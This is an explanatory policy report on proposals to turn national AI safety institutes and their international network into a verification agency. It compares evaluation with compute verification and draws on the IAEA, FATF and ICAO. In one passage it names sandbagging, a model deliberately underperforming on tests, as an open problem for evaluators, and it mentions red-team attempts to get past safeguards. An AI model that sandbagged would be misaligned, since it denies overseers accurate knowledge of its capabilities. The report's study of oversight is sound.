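# Proposals to build an international AI verification agency from national AI safety institutes

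## What are the national AI safety institutes, and what would an international verification agency do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models to learn what they can do and how they behave. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) counted ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan, and noted that the British had often helped. Their names vary, and the British and American bodies have dropped "safety" from theirs, but "institute" is still a usable shorthand for all of them.

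Since 2023 think tanks, academics, AI companies and political leaders have proposed using these institutes as the starting point for an international body. In some versions the body would test AI systems on behalf of many governments. In others it would be a verification agency, an organisation with its own legal mandate and staff that checks whether states, or the companies inside them, are keeping rules they have accepted. The institutes already employ people who know how to test a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability), and they already deal with the companies that build such models. A new agency would otherwise have to hire those people and build those relationships from scratch. Starting an international body from the staff, methods or legal authority of the national institutes can be called "seeding".

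How far the institutes could seed a verification agency depends on how much their current work differs from what the agency would have to do, and the two differ considerably.

### What the British and American institutes do

The British institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The minister for AI told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that it had more than 100 technical specialists. They mainly test models that companies have not yet released to the public. Companies give them access, and they look for dangerous capabilities and try to get around the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for running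 tests. Several other national institutes and a number of independent evaluators, some of them American, use it, so an international agency would start with at least one common tool.

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would focus on national security risks and crime. The institute has had no legal powers under either name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could change that.

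This weakness had practical consequences in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to hold back new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked with the companies and with Washington to keep pre-release access, and that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That access still depends on the goodwill of companies that answer to another government.

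The American institute has a similar history. It was created in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Trump administration officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standard-setting. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

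CAISI's access to models also comes from voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

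The administration has since moved part of this work elsewhere. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, with no licence or clearance required, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has the central role. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides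 which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

CAISI's position weakened over the same months. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd cited press reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and he asked two White House officials to let it continue publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July, a few months after taking the post, and CyberScoop reported that the head of NIST would serve as acting director. Earlier in the year, MeriTalk reported on an effort in Congress to write CAISI into law, which would at least make it harder for an administration to rename or shrink it.

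The US government does have power over AI companies. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But that power belongs to offices other than CAISI, which tests models, so an international body that took over CAISI's staff and methods would not acquire it. The European Union has brought testing and legal power closer together. Its AI Office, which represents it among the institutes, can use the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself.

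### The Network

Ten governments linked their institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The launch followed a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul six months earlier. The members chose to work on research, testing, guidance on how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

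The mission statement describes joint testing as something members might do, though they had already run a first exercise by the time they met. American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same kinds of test on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B and compared the results. Two more exercises followed in 2025, one on how models behave across different languages and one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In all three exercises, the members were mainly examining their own methods, and no model passed or failed. If two laboratories test the same model and get different scores, something in the procedure caused the difference, and neither can make much use of the other's score until they know what it was.

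In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will act as Network Coordinator. The group kept the same members but dropped "Safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

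The two leading members describe the group differently. The British government says its purpose is shared scientific understanding and public trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the Network and takes part in order to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A group with the American purpose could still produce good measurement science, but it would have more trouble becoming an inspectorate that its members' rivals were willing to let in.

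What the Network has published so far is technical. In February 2026 it put out a list of practices on which members agreed, along with open questions, for automated evaluations. Australia's Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines these as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often with another language model doing the scoring. A fuller document, the Network's first best-practice guidance, followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a major machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises what it covers:

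- defining what an evaluation is for, and choosing benchmarks that fit;
- making results comparable, both in how the model generates its outputs and in how evaluators score them;
- eliciting capabilities, which means working to draw out the best performance a model can give, so that a poor score reflects the model and not a clumsy test;
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding faults.

The guidance is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Three members published shorter pieces on questions it leaves open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as people use them, whereas most tests examine only the model. The French institute wrote about setting priorities when time and computing power are short, and advised evaluators to start with the decision the test is meant to inform. Canada's institute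 argued for as much transparency about methods as possible, except for material that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. The same exception would apply in any international agency built from the institutes, which may then be unable to show states the evidence for findings it needs them to accept.

The Network's founding mission statement describes it as a forum. Technical offices issued the statement to set out what they "plan" and "intend" to do, and it does not bind states under international law as a treaty would. It creates no organisation that could have legal personality, the standing to sign contracts, employ staff and make agreements with governments in its own name. The December 2025 announcement added a coordinator but mentioned no charter or secretariat. Members offer to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so each is free to share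 nothing. None accepted a duty to open a laboratory or data centre to the others. The UK institute had no right of entry to share with other members, because it could not enter a laboratory or data centre in Britain without an invitation.

### Evaluation and verification

The Network's guidance covers only evaluation, which means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Verification is a different activity, which Harack, Trager and colleagues define in *Verification for International AI Governance* as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The term extends naturally to checks on companies that have accepted a rule.

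According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, American evaluations focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, testers obtain a version with reduced safeguards and give it the problems that person would have to solve. Specialists score the answers, and the testers assess how much the model adds to what the person could find without it. They may then repeat the test with the safeguards on and try to get past them. The result is a finding about one model, and testers can reach it even if no rule has been broken or no relevant rule exists.

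Suppose states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a figure used here only for illustration. Such a limit is called a compute threshold, an amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 10²⁰ operations a second and reaches the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. To know whether a state has kept the agreement, an inspector needs to know how many such chips it has, how long they ran, and whether they were training one model or doing many unrelated jobs. An inspector can't learn any of this by testing the finished model, because a model carries no reliable record of the computation used to train it. The state might also never hand the model over or admit that it exists.

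The inspector is also trying to show that no forbidden run took place, and finding none may only mean that the inspector looked in the wrong building. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem harder by assuming that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could then do the work of the large cluster, and no single site would stand out. They also assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which gives a state legitimate reasons to keep inspectors away from some of its computers.

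Harack and colleagues focus on chips because they are physical objects that must be made, shipped and installed, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. States can learn the broad shape of each other's investment in computing and power supply through satellite images and intelligence work. More detailed checks need cooperation, with the inspected state trying to prove its compliance and the others examining the proof. One scheme in the report combines special-purpose verification hardware, which states would install in data centres, with a jointly checked data centre that runs computations without exposing the secrets in them. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate depends on money and political will, and no data centre has the hardware yet.

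Evaluation and verification can overlap. If the agreed rule were that nobody may release a model that gives substantial help with chemical weapons, then evaluating the model would be part of verifying the rule, and the institutes' experience would be directly relevant. Evaluation can also catch dangerous models that a compute limit misses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a state could build such a model while staying under the limit. But evaluation has limits too. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems.

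Seeding an agency from the institutes therefore gives it a good part of what it needs for rules about models, but much less of what it needs for rules about training. The institutes know how to test models but have no comparable record in counting chips or inspecting data centres. Britain has begun to show some interest in hardware verification, though so far only as possible future work. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help with verification, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to consider a research programme on it.

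### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Most proposals for an AI agency borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957 and gives it legal personality and the power to employ inspectors. About 180 states now belong, but a member is open to inspection only if it also signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must sign one that covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and inspectors then visit, compare its records with the material on site, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras behind. After Iraq turned out to have run a secret weapons programme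 alongside its declared sites, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states have much lighter obligations and choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. When inspectors find a breach, the matter goes to a board of 35 states, which can refer it to the United Nations Security Council. The agency itself cannot force a state to comply. Inspectors could count AI chips as they do plutonium, but plutonium has few uses, while the same chip can train a forbidden model or forecast the weather.

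### Four questions and four kinds of proposal

Proposals for an international AI verification agency differ in the powers, membership, funding and legal basis they would give it. Its powers could range from publishing test methods to entering data centres and ordering a training run to stop. A small group of like-minded governments could form an agency quickly, but it could not verify anything about states that stayed outside. Funding could come from national budgets, charges on AI companies or fixed contributions from member states, and the choice would affect who had influence over the agency and what kind. Governments can set up a forum with a joint statement, as they did in San Francisco, but a standing right to inspect in other countries generally requires those countries to bind themselves in law. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

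The answer to one question narrows the possible answers to the others. For example, an agency that can halt training is unlikely to be acceptable without a treaty, and needing a treaty limits who will join.

The proposals published from 2023 to 2026 fall into four kinds:

1. **A stronger network.** The institutes stay national and keep their present legal status. They add a permanent secretariat, common standards or a promise to accept each other's test results, and governments do without a treaty.
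2. **An agency that audits national regulators.** An international body certifies that a state regulates its AI companies properly, an arrangement with the name jurisdictional certification. National authorities go on inspecting the companies themselves.
3. **A treaty that empowers the institutes.** Governments write the network of institutes into international law and give it authority that its members do not have at home, including some authority over one another.
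4. **A new agency without them.** Negotiators found an organisation with its own inspectors, usually to police limits on training. The institutes appear as a useful precedent or do not appear at all.

Only the first three involve seeding, and in the second the seeding is often limited, because a body that audits regulators needs lawyers and auditors at least as much as people who can test a model. The stronger network requires the least from governments.

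## Could the existing network of institutes be strengthened without a treaty?

Without signing a treaty, governments could give the Network a permanent office and a shared budget, and promise to accept one another's test results. Four groups of researchers recommended such steps in 2024, and the Network has since taken some of them. These steps help friendly governments test models together. It is harder to say whether they would also help a government check that an unfriendly one had kept to a limit, and this question became prominent only later.

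### What researchers proposed in 2024

All four groups wrote before the Network first met in San Francisco, so they were advising a body that hardly existed. The earliest text, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, July 2024), came out of a workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, so the text does not name who said what. Participants saw the institutes as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers, and some thought a network might coordinate those efforts across borders.

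In October 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, in which it put nine questions to the Network's members and answered each with a recommendation. Microsoft helped pay for the work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) gives the most detailed design. It was written for another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report called *Weaving a Safety Net*, then summarized it in *Safer together* (2024) on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

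| Proposal | Work for the Network | Secretariat | Funding | Later binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziosi and colleagues | Coordinating the institutes' testing and standards work | The summary mentions none | The summary mentions none | The summary mentions none |
| CSIS | A research agenda, then common testing methods | Silent | Silent on a joint fund; members who give more get more say | Silent |
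| Adan and colleagues | Evaluations, consensus on good practice, exchange of information | Small, with permanent and rotating seats | A joint fund, voluntary at first | Silent |
| The Future Society | Joint testing, mutual recognition of results, response to incidents | Three possible models | Shares in proportion to GDP, if an international organisation is the host | Silent |

Nobody proposed a treaty, which is unsurprising because the ten governments were deciding what their technical staff should do at a two-day meeting, and CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. But the lack of a proposal leaves open whether a stronger network would be a step towards a verification agency or a reason to do without one.

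Adan and colleagues propose that the Network choose topics that are urgent for safety, suit the institutes' technical staff and benefit from international cooperation. They also consider what members can safely share. An institute risks little by explaining how its government set it up or which software it uses for tests. It has good reason to withhold the architecture of a company's model, or a technique for drawing more capability out of one, because a rival could use either to build a stronger model. Sharing test results would inform every member government of the risks, even if only one or two had access to the model. However, companies might then offer less access, and some results bear on national security.

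CSIS was more cautious about how much a set of new institutes could take on. It advised them to pick a few projects they could finish soon, beginning with a research agenda, and to work on common testing methods in the medium term. It thought common methods would help both regulators and companies. If governments all measured a model's robustness in the same way, each could still set its own required level, as they do with cars and aircraft, and developers wouldn't have to prove that a product is safe by a different metric in each market.

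Mutual recognition, which The Future Society proposed, would go further. Once one member's institute had tested a model, the other members would accept the result instead of repeating the tests. Developers would save time and money, and small institutes could concentrate on what they do best. However, a government would be relying on a foreign institute's findings about risks to its own population. The Future Society warned that a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel could cause institutes to stop collaborating. The British institute's 17 days without new American models in September 2026 came close to that. If Britain had by then stopped testing for some risks and left them to CAISI, it would have depended on CAISI continuing to send its results.

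Only one of the four designs directly addresses verification, and only for companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, several AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state what precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network work out what a good framework contains and develop methods for verifying that companies do what they have promised. They leave governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they consider this more a matter of values than of measurement.

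They also advise against giving the Network itself access to unreleased models. Such access would let more institutes take part in testing and save companies from dealing with each one separately. But details of an advanced model could leak through the member with the weakest cybersecurity, and companies would rather choose whom they deal with. They also argue that companies probably share models with the American and British governments because they operate in those countries and those governments can put pressure on them, which the Network cannot do. This last reason matters most for a proposed verification agency, because an international body with the same staff and test methods would start with less access than the institutes it came from, unless governments gave it a substitute for that pressure.

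### Who would run the Network and who would pay

In 2024 the American and British institutes did most of the Network's organising, with help from departments such as the US State Department. Adan and colleagues wanted to turn this arrangement into a proper secretariat. The most experienced institutes, probably the American and British ones, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other members would rotate alongside them. The secretariat would organise meetings and share information, but would have little power of its own. They wanted the Network to remain a forum for cooperation, at least in its early years. The closest they come to describing a path from the Network to an agency is their observation that the secretariats of international organisations have tended to grow, so a small one now would not rule out a larger one later.

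The proposal also sets out three tiers of membership beneath the secretariat. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and access to everything the Network shares. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups and watch decisions being made but could not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could be observers and help with particular projects. China could join as an associate, or the Network could admit individual Chinese research centres as observers without admitting the government. The tiers would let members work with a rival on some subjects without giving it access to everything they share. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) distinguishes three models of membership for writing standards.

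CSIS's plan has no secretariat and focuses more on who leads. The Network worked by consensus or by letting members opt in to projects, which keeps everyone content but makes it hard to do anything ambitious. CSIS recommended giving members more say the more money, time and expertise they contribute. It expected the United States and Britain to lead on those terms, and it urged the United States to earn the position by committing resources. The rule would encourage members to contribute, but it would also let the member governments with the most advanced AI industries direct the Network, which is a drawback if the aim is ever to persuade China to accept the Network's findings.

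A voluntary network could come closest to a permanent organisation through its choice of host for a secretariat. The Future Society compared a secretariat that moves from country to country, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an international organisation such as the UN or the OECD. A rotating secretariat spreads influence but loses continuity with each move. A fixed national home is stable, but other members may suspect the host of favouring itself. An international organisation would give the member institutes legal immunity and a way to share costs in proportion to the size of each country's economy, but its procedures would be slower and it would probably give less attention to frontier risks.

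Hosting the Network's secretariat at the OECD has a legal benefit that deserves more weight than The Future Society gives it. The OECD has legal personality, which the Network lacks, so the Network would get a permanent staff without its members having to negotiate a founding treaty. Those staff could keep records, run secure channels and publish methods. Hosting would not give them the right to enter a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, because the OECD cannot give the Network rights over countries that have not agreed to them.

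Adan and colleagues propose a joint fund to pay for the secretariat and working groups, and to help members that could not otherwise afford to take part. Governments would contribute voluntarily at first and later, if the Network became more established, by a formula based on something like GDP. Companies and philanthropies could sponsor particular projects, provided that the Network disclosed who had paid for what.

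### What the Network has done since

The network's launch in November 2024 delivered much of what CSIS had asked for. Members published a mission statement with four priorities and a joint statement that called for risk assessments to be, among other things, transparent and reproducible. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the United States became the first chair, while governance, structure and the frequency of meetings were left for discussion at the event. CSIS had also wanted members to say how they would work together, but the mission statement covered only what they would work on.

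Since then the Network has made the most progress on methods. Three joint exercises gave members practice in working together, and members began to specialise, as CSIS and The Future Society had both suggested they might. In the exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led those for cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. At least recently, members have met roughly every six months, as CSIS recommended, with meetings in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, and another planned in between at a summit in India.

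The common methods themselves are narrower than the 2024 proposals envisaged. CSIS gave red teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, as its example of something all institutes should understand in the same way. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that the Network issued under its new initials, leaves red teaming out. It also leaves out several kinds of test that matter for dangerous capabilities:

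- tests of AI agents, which the Network intends to take up next, according to the AI Security Institute;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the answers;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.

The guidance mostly covers tests that a computer can score. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, although interpreting tests was among the examples in the four priorities of 2024. This is a reasonable scope for a first document, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. But a rule against models that help people build chemical weapons would need expert assessment and uplift studies, and members have not yet published a common method for either.

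The organisational recommendations have had less success. Britain took over the leading role from the United States as Coordinator, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as a role for 2026. Britain has the best-funded institute in the group, so its leadership fits the CSIS principle that leadership should follow contribution. If the role passes to another member each year, the arrangement will resemble The Future Society's rotating secretariat and share its problem of lost continuity. The Network has announced no permanent secretariat or membership tiers, and it has the same ten members in 2026 as in 2024. Industry and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, which is perhaps an informal version of the observer tier.

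The Network also has no common fund. Its launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound generated by AI), but none of that was for running the Network, and each donor spent its own money through its own channels. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years to its institute's programme, Australia about $1.4 million a year through its national science agency, and the Knight Foundation, an American philanthropy, $3 million for scholarship. The American government's $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

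The Network hasn't announced mutual recognition of results either, or a joint procedure for incidents, or the secure channel for sensitive information that Adan and colleagues wanted. It seems to have carried out the recommendations that needed only staff time from its members, but not those that required governments to contribute money or rely on somebody else's judgement. The change of administration in Washington surely played a part, but this pattern is common in voluntary groups.

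### The case for staying a network

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on Internet policy, regards the lack of a centre as an advantage. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on frontier AI, including mandatory testing before release, and for work on a new international institution. In his response, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), Komaitis supports the controls but is sceptical of the institution.

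He argues that very few public bodies can test a frontier model and challenge its developer's claims, so governments depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He thinks one global institution would not solve this, because each country needs its own people who understand how AI works in its language, public services and law. In his example, a researcher in Nairobi notices a language problem that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. He would instead build expertise in many places and connect it.

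The Internet is his evidence that this can work on a global scale. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write the technical standards, regional registries hand out blocks of numerical addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the identifiers that must be unique worldwide. No single organization runs the whole system, and these bodies emerged one at a time as problems arose.

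Komaitis leans most on the history of Internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted large parts of the Internet, and the people trying to stop it had no organised way to work together. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body for handling such incidents, followed. It did not become a world authority; companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams, and in 1990 teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information across borders. A flaw in one network can harm thousands of others, so every team had a reason to report what it found. Komaitis wants the institutes to develop in the same way, with common standards for testing and reporting, trusted channels for sensitive material, controlled access to models, and accreditation, which would require an institute to demonstrate the technical skill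 and security to handle frontier systems.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a related case for many centres of effort working in parallel. This approach has a practical advantage. If five institutes test a model independently, a developer who wants to hide a dangerous ability has to get past all five, and one laboratory's mistake will probably show up when the others fail to reproduce its result. A single agency with a single method could make the same mistake about every model it examined.

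The comparison with the Internet is weaker on two points. First, AI is far more concentrated, as Komaitis concedes. A response team can examine its own organisation's network whenever it likes, but an institute in Nairobi can examine an unreleased model only if a company on another continent agrees. A network of institutes could therefore have plenty of expertise but little to apply it to, which is presumably why he asks for controlled access. Second, the Internet was more centralised than his account suggests. Until 2016 ICANN managed the top of the address system under contract to the US Department of Commerce, an arrangement other governments complained about for years.

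The more serious difficulty is that FIRST does not try to establish whether a government is keeping flaws secret for its spies to use, and it would be badly placed to find out. Its teams defend networks against attackers, and all of them gain when a flaw becomes known and is repaired. An agreement to limit AI would need a way to answer that sort of question about governments. Komaitis's model is persuasive on his main concern, whether governments can stand up to companies, but he says much less about whether governments can trust each other.

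### What a rival government could learn from shared tests

In a hypothetical example, two rival governments agree that no company on their territory will release a model that scores above 50 per cent on a certain chemistry test. The two governments' institutes use the same methods and send each other their results.

Common methods would make a real difference to such an arrangement, because the more closely two institutes follow one procedure, the harder it is for either to blame an embarrassing score on the other's technique. Even two honest institutes will get different scores. If each draws 400 questions at random from the same large pool, and the model's true score is 50 per cent, each result has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two results is about 3.5 points, so gaps of up to 7 points would be normal.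 With 10,000 questions each, that range shrinks to about 1.4 points. Different prompts or scoring rules can widen the gap again, and the Network's first exercise showed that small differences in method can affect results.

The shared procedure cannot ensure that evaluators try hard, though. Getting the best performance out of a model takes repeated work on prompts and settings, and the right settings for one model may be wrong for another. For this reason, NAAIMES asks for consistent scoring but lets evaluators vary how they question the model, depending on what they want to learn. A government that wanted its own company's model to pass could have its institute stop early and report 45 per cent, which would look like an honest result. Under the guidance, evaluators should record each change they make and its effect, and a rival who saw those records could tell a half-hearted attempt from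 a thorough one. But the records of a chemical weapons test are the kind of material that Canada's institute says evaluators should withhold.

Accreditation would not close this gap. It could assure the rival that the institute has competent staff and protects confidential information, but the staff would still work for a government with a stake in the outcome. Their competence would also make it easier for them to produce a misleading result that nobody can fault. Importers accept the same weakness in a foreign laboratory's safety certificate for a kettle because they can buy the kettle and test it themselves.

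An institute can test some AI models without the developer's cooperation. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, a rival institute can download them, remove the safeguards and run any test it likes. If the company offers the model only as an online service, the rival can test it only with the safeguards in place, and may underestimate what the model could do without them. For rules about released models, a network with common methods could therefore provide a fair amount of assurance without a treaty, because each side would check the other's models and neither could easily dismiss the findings.

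Governments would still have to rely on what their rivals choose to report about anything that a company or government keeps private. The institutes might exchange accurate, comparable results on thirty models while another model, with military uses, remained in an undisclosed data centre. Shared tests also cannot show whether a developer has complied with a limit on training computation, because checking that would require counting chips.

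Voluntary cooperation could go somewhat beyond exchanging reports. Two rivals might invite each other's staff to watch a test on an unreleased model, much as American, British and Singaporean staff jointly tested a public one. Governments have good reasons to accept such an invitation when relations are calm, but either side can decline without explanation when relations are bad and the assurance would be most valuable. A member that withholds a result breaks no promise under the Network's mission statement, and the others can draw no firm conclusion from it. By contrast, a state breaks a rule if it turns away an inspector whom its nuclear safeguards agreement entitles to enter, and other governments can act on that breach without knowing what is in the building.

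## Could an international agency audit national regulators and leave them to inspect the companies?

Governments dislike giving foreign inspectors a right of entry. AI companies also have reason to resist it, because an inspector who learns enough about how a company trains its models to judge whether they are safe may also learn enough to help a competitor. One way around this is for each country's regulator to inspect the companies on its own territory, while an international agency checks whether the regulator is doing its job.

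The idea took shape in July 2023, a few months before Britain opened the first AI safety institute, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four kinds of international body that governments might want. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, a Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power. The fourth, and the one relevant to verification, is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.

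Monitoring could range from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to outsiders inspecting large data centres. Between those extremes, an international organisation could examine each country's rules and, in some cases, how well the country enforces them. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, and they did not commit to any one level. They mentioned the Foundation Model Taskforce, the planned British team that later became the first AI safety institute, only as a possible start for shared safety research.

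### Certifying countries instead of companies

A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out the middle option in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The twelve authors came from universities, research centres and Microsoft. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states or other territories with their own laws, instead of companies. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. They reasoned that companies do most of the advanced work and that waiting for arms control would take too long.

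The IAIO would write the standards together with national regulators, companies and academics, because a small number of companies hold most of the expertise. Relying on these companies makes it hard to update standards without revealing their discoveries, a problem the proposal does not fully solve. If a company discovered a method that got ten times as much out of the same computation, a compute threshold set without knowledge of the method would be ten times too high, but explaining why it should be lowered would alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a stricter standard without giving its reasons, though they accept that other states would find this less persuasive.

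The standards would require each country to run a licensing system, and the proposal sketches three licences:

- **For models** above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ operations as an illustration. The developer tells the regulator beforehand about its training methods, data and hardware, and the company or a third party evaluates the model.
- **For companies** that train large models. They have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
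- **For data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They account for every chip they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report customers who train frontier models.

The illustrative threshold shows how quickly such numbers go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4, released five months before the proposal, took about twenty times that much computation to train. The proposal says the IAIO would have to adjust the figure.

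To certify a country, the IAIO would check whether it had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The second check comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF examines whether countries have adopted its 40 recommendations, and separately whether their systems achieve 11 practical outcomes. The outcomes are more informative because a parliament can easily copy a model law. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

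Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would outlaw imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell advanced chips there. In a stricter version of the proposal, a country must enact these trade bans to earn its own certificate. International punishment usually fails because each state would rather let others bear the cost, but under this version a state that did nothing would lose its own market access. The stricter version would take more political will to start, and if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow.

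This arrangement resembles civil aviation more than nuclear safeguards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can ban that country's airlines from American airports if it does not. The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way, and ports elsewhere may detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues find aviation's record encouraging, since accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of that, so the figures are weak evidence of what the audits achieved.

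They think the IAIO would not need a treaty, because states would follow its standards to protect their own interests and their trade. They cite the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes industrial standards, and ICANN as bodies that governments or private groups set up without a treaty. Each participating state would still have to pass its own trade law, so the plan would replace one difficult ratification with many national laws. ICAO itself has a founding treaty, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944.

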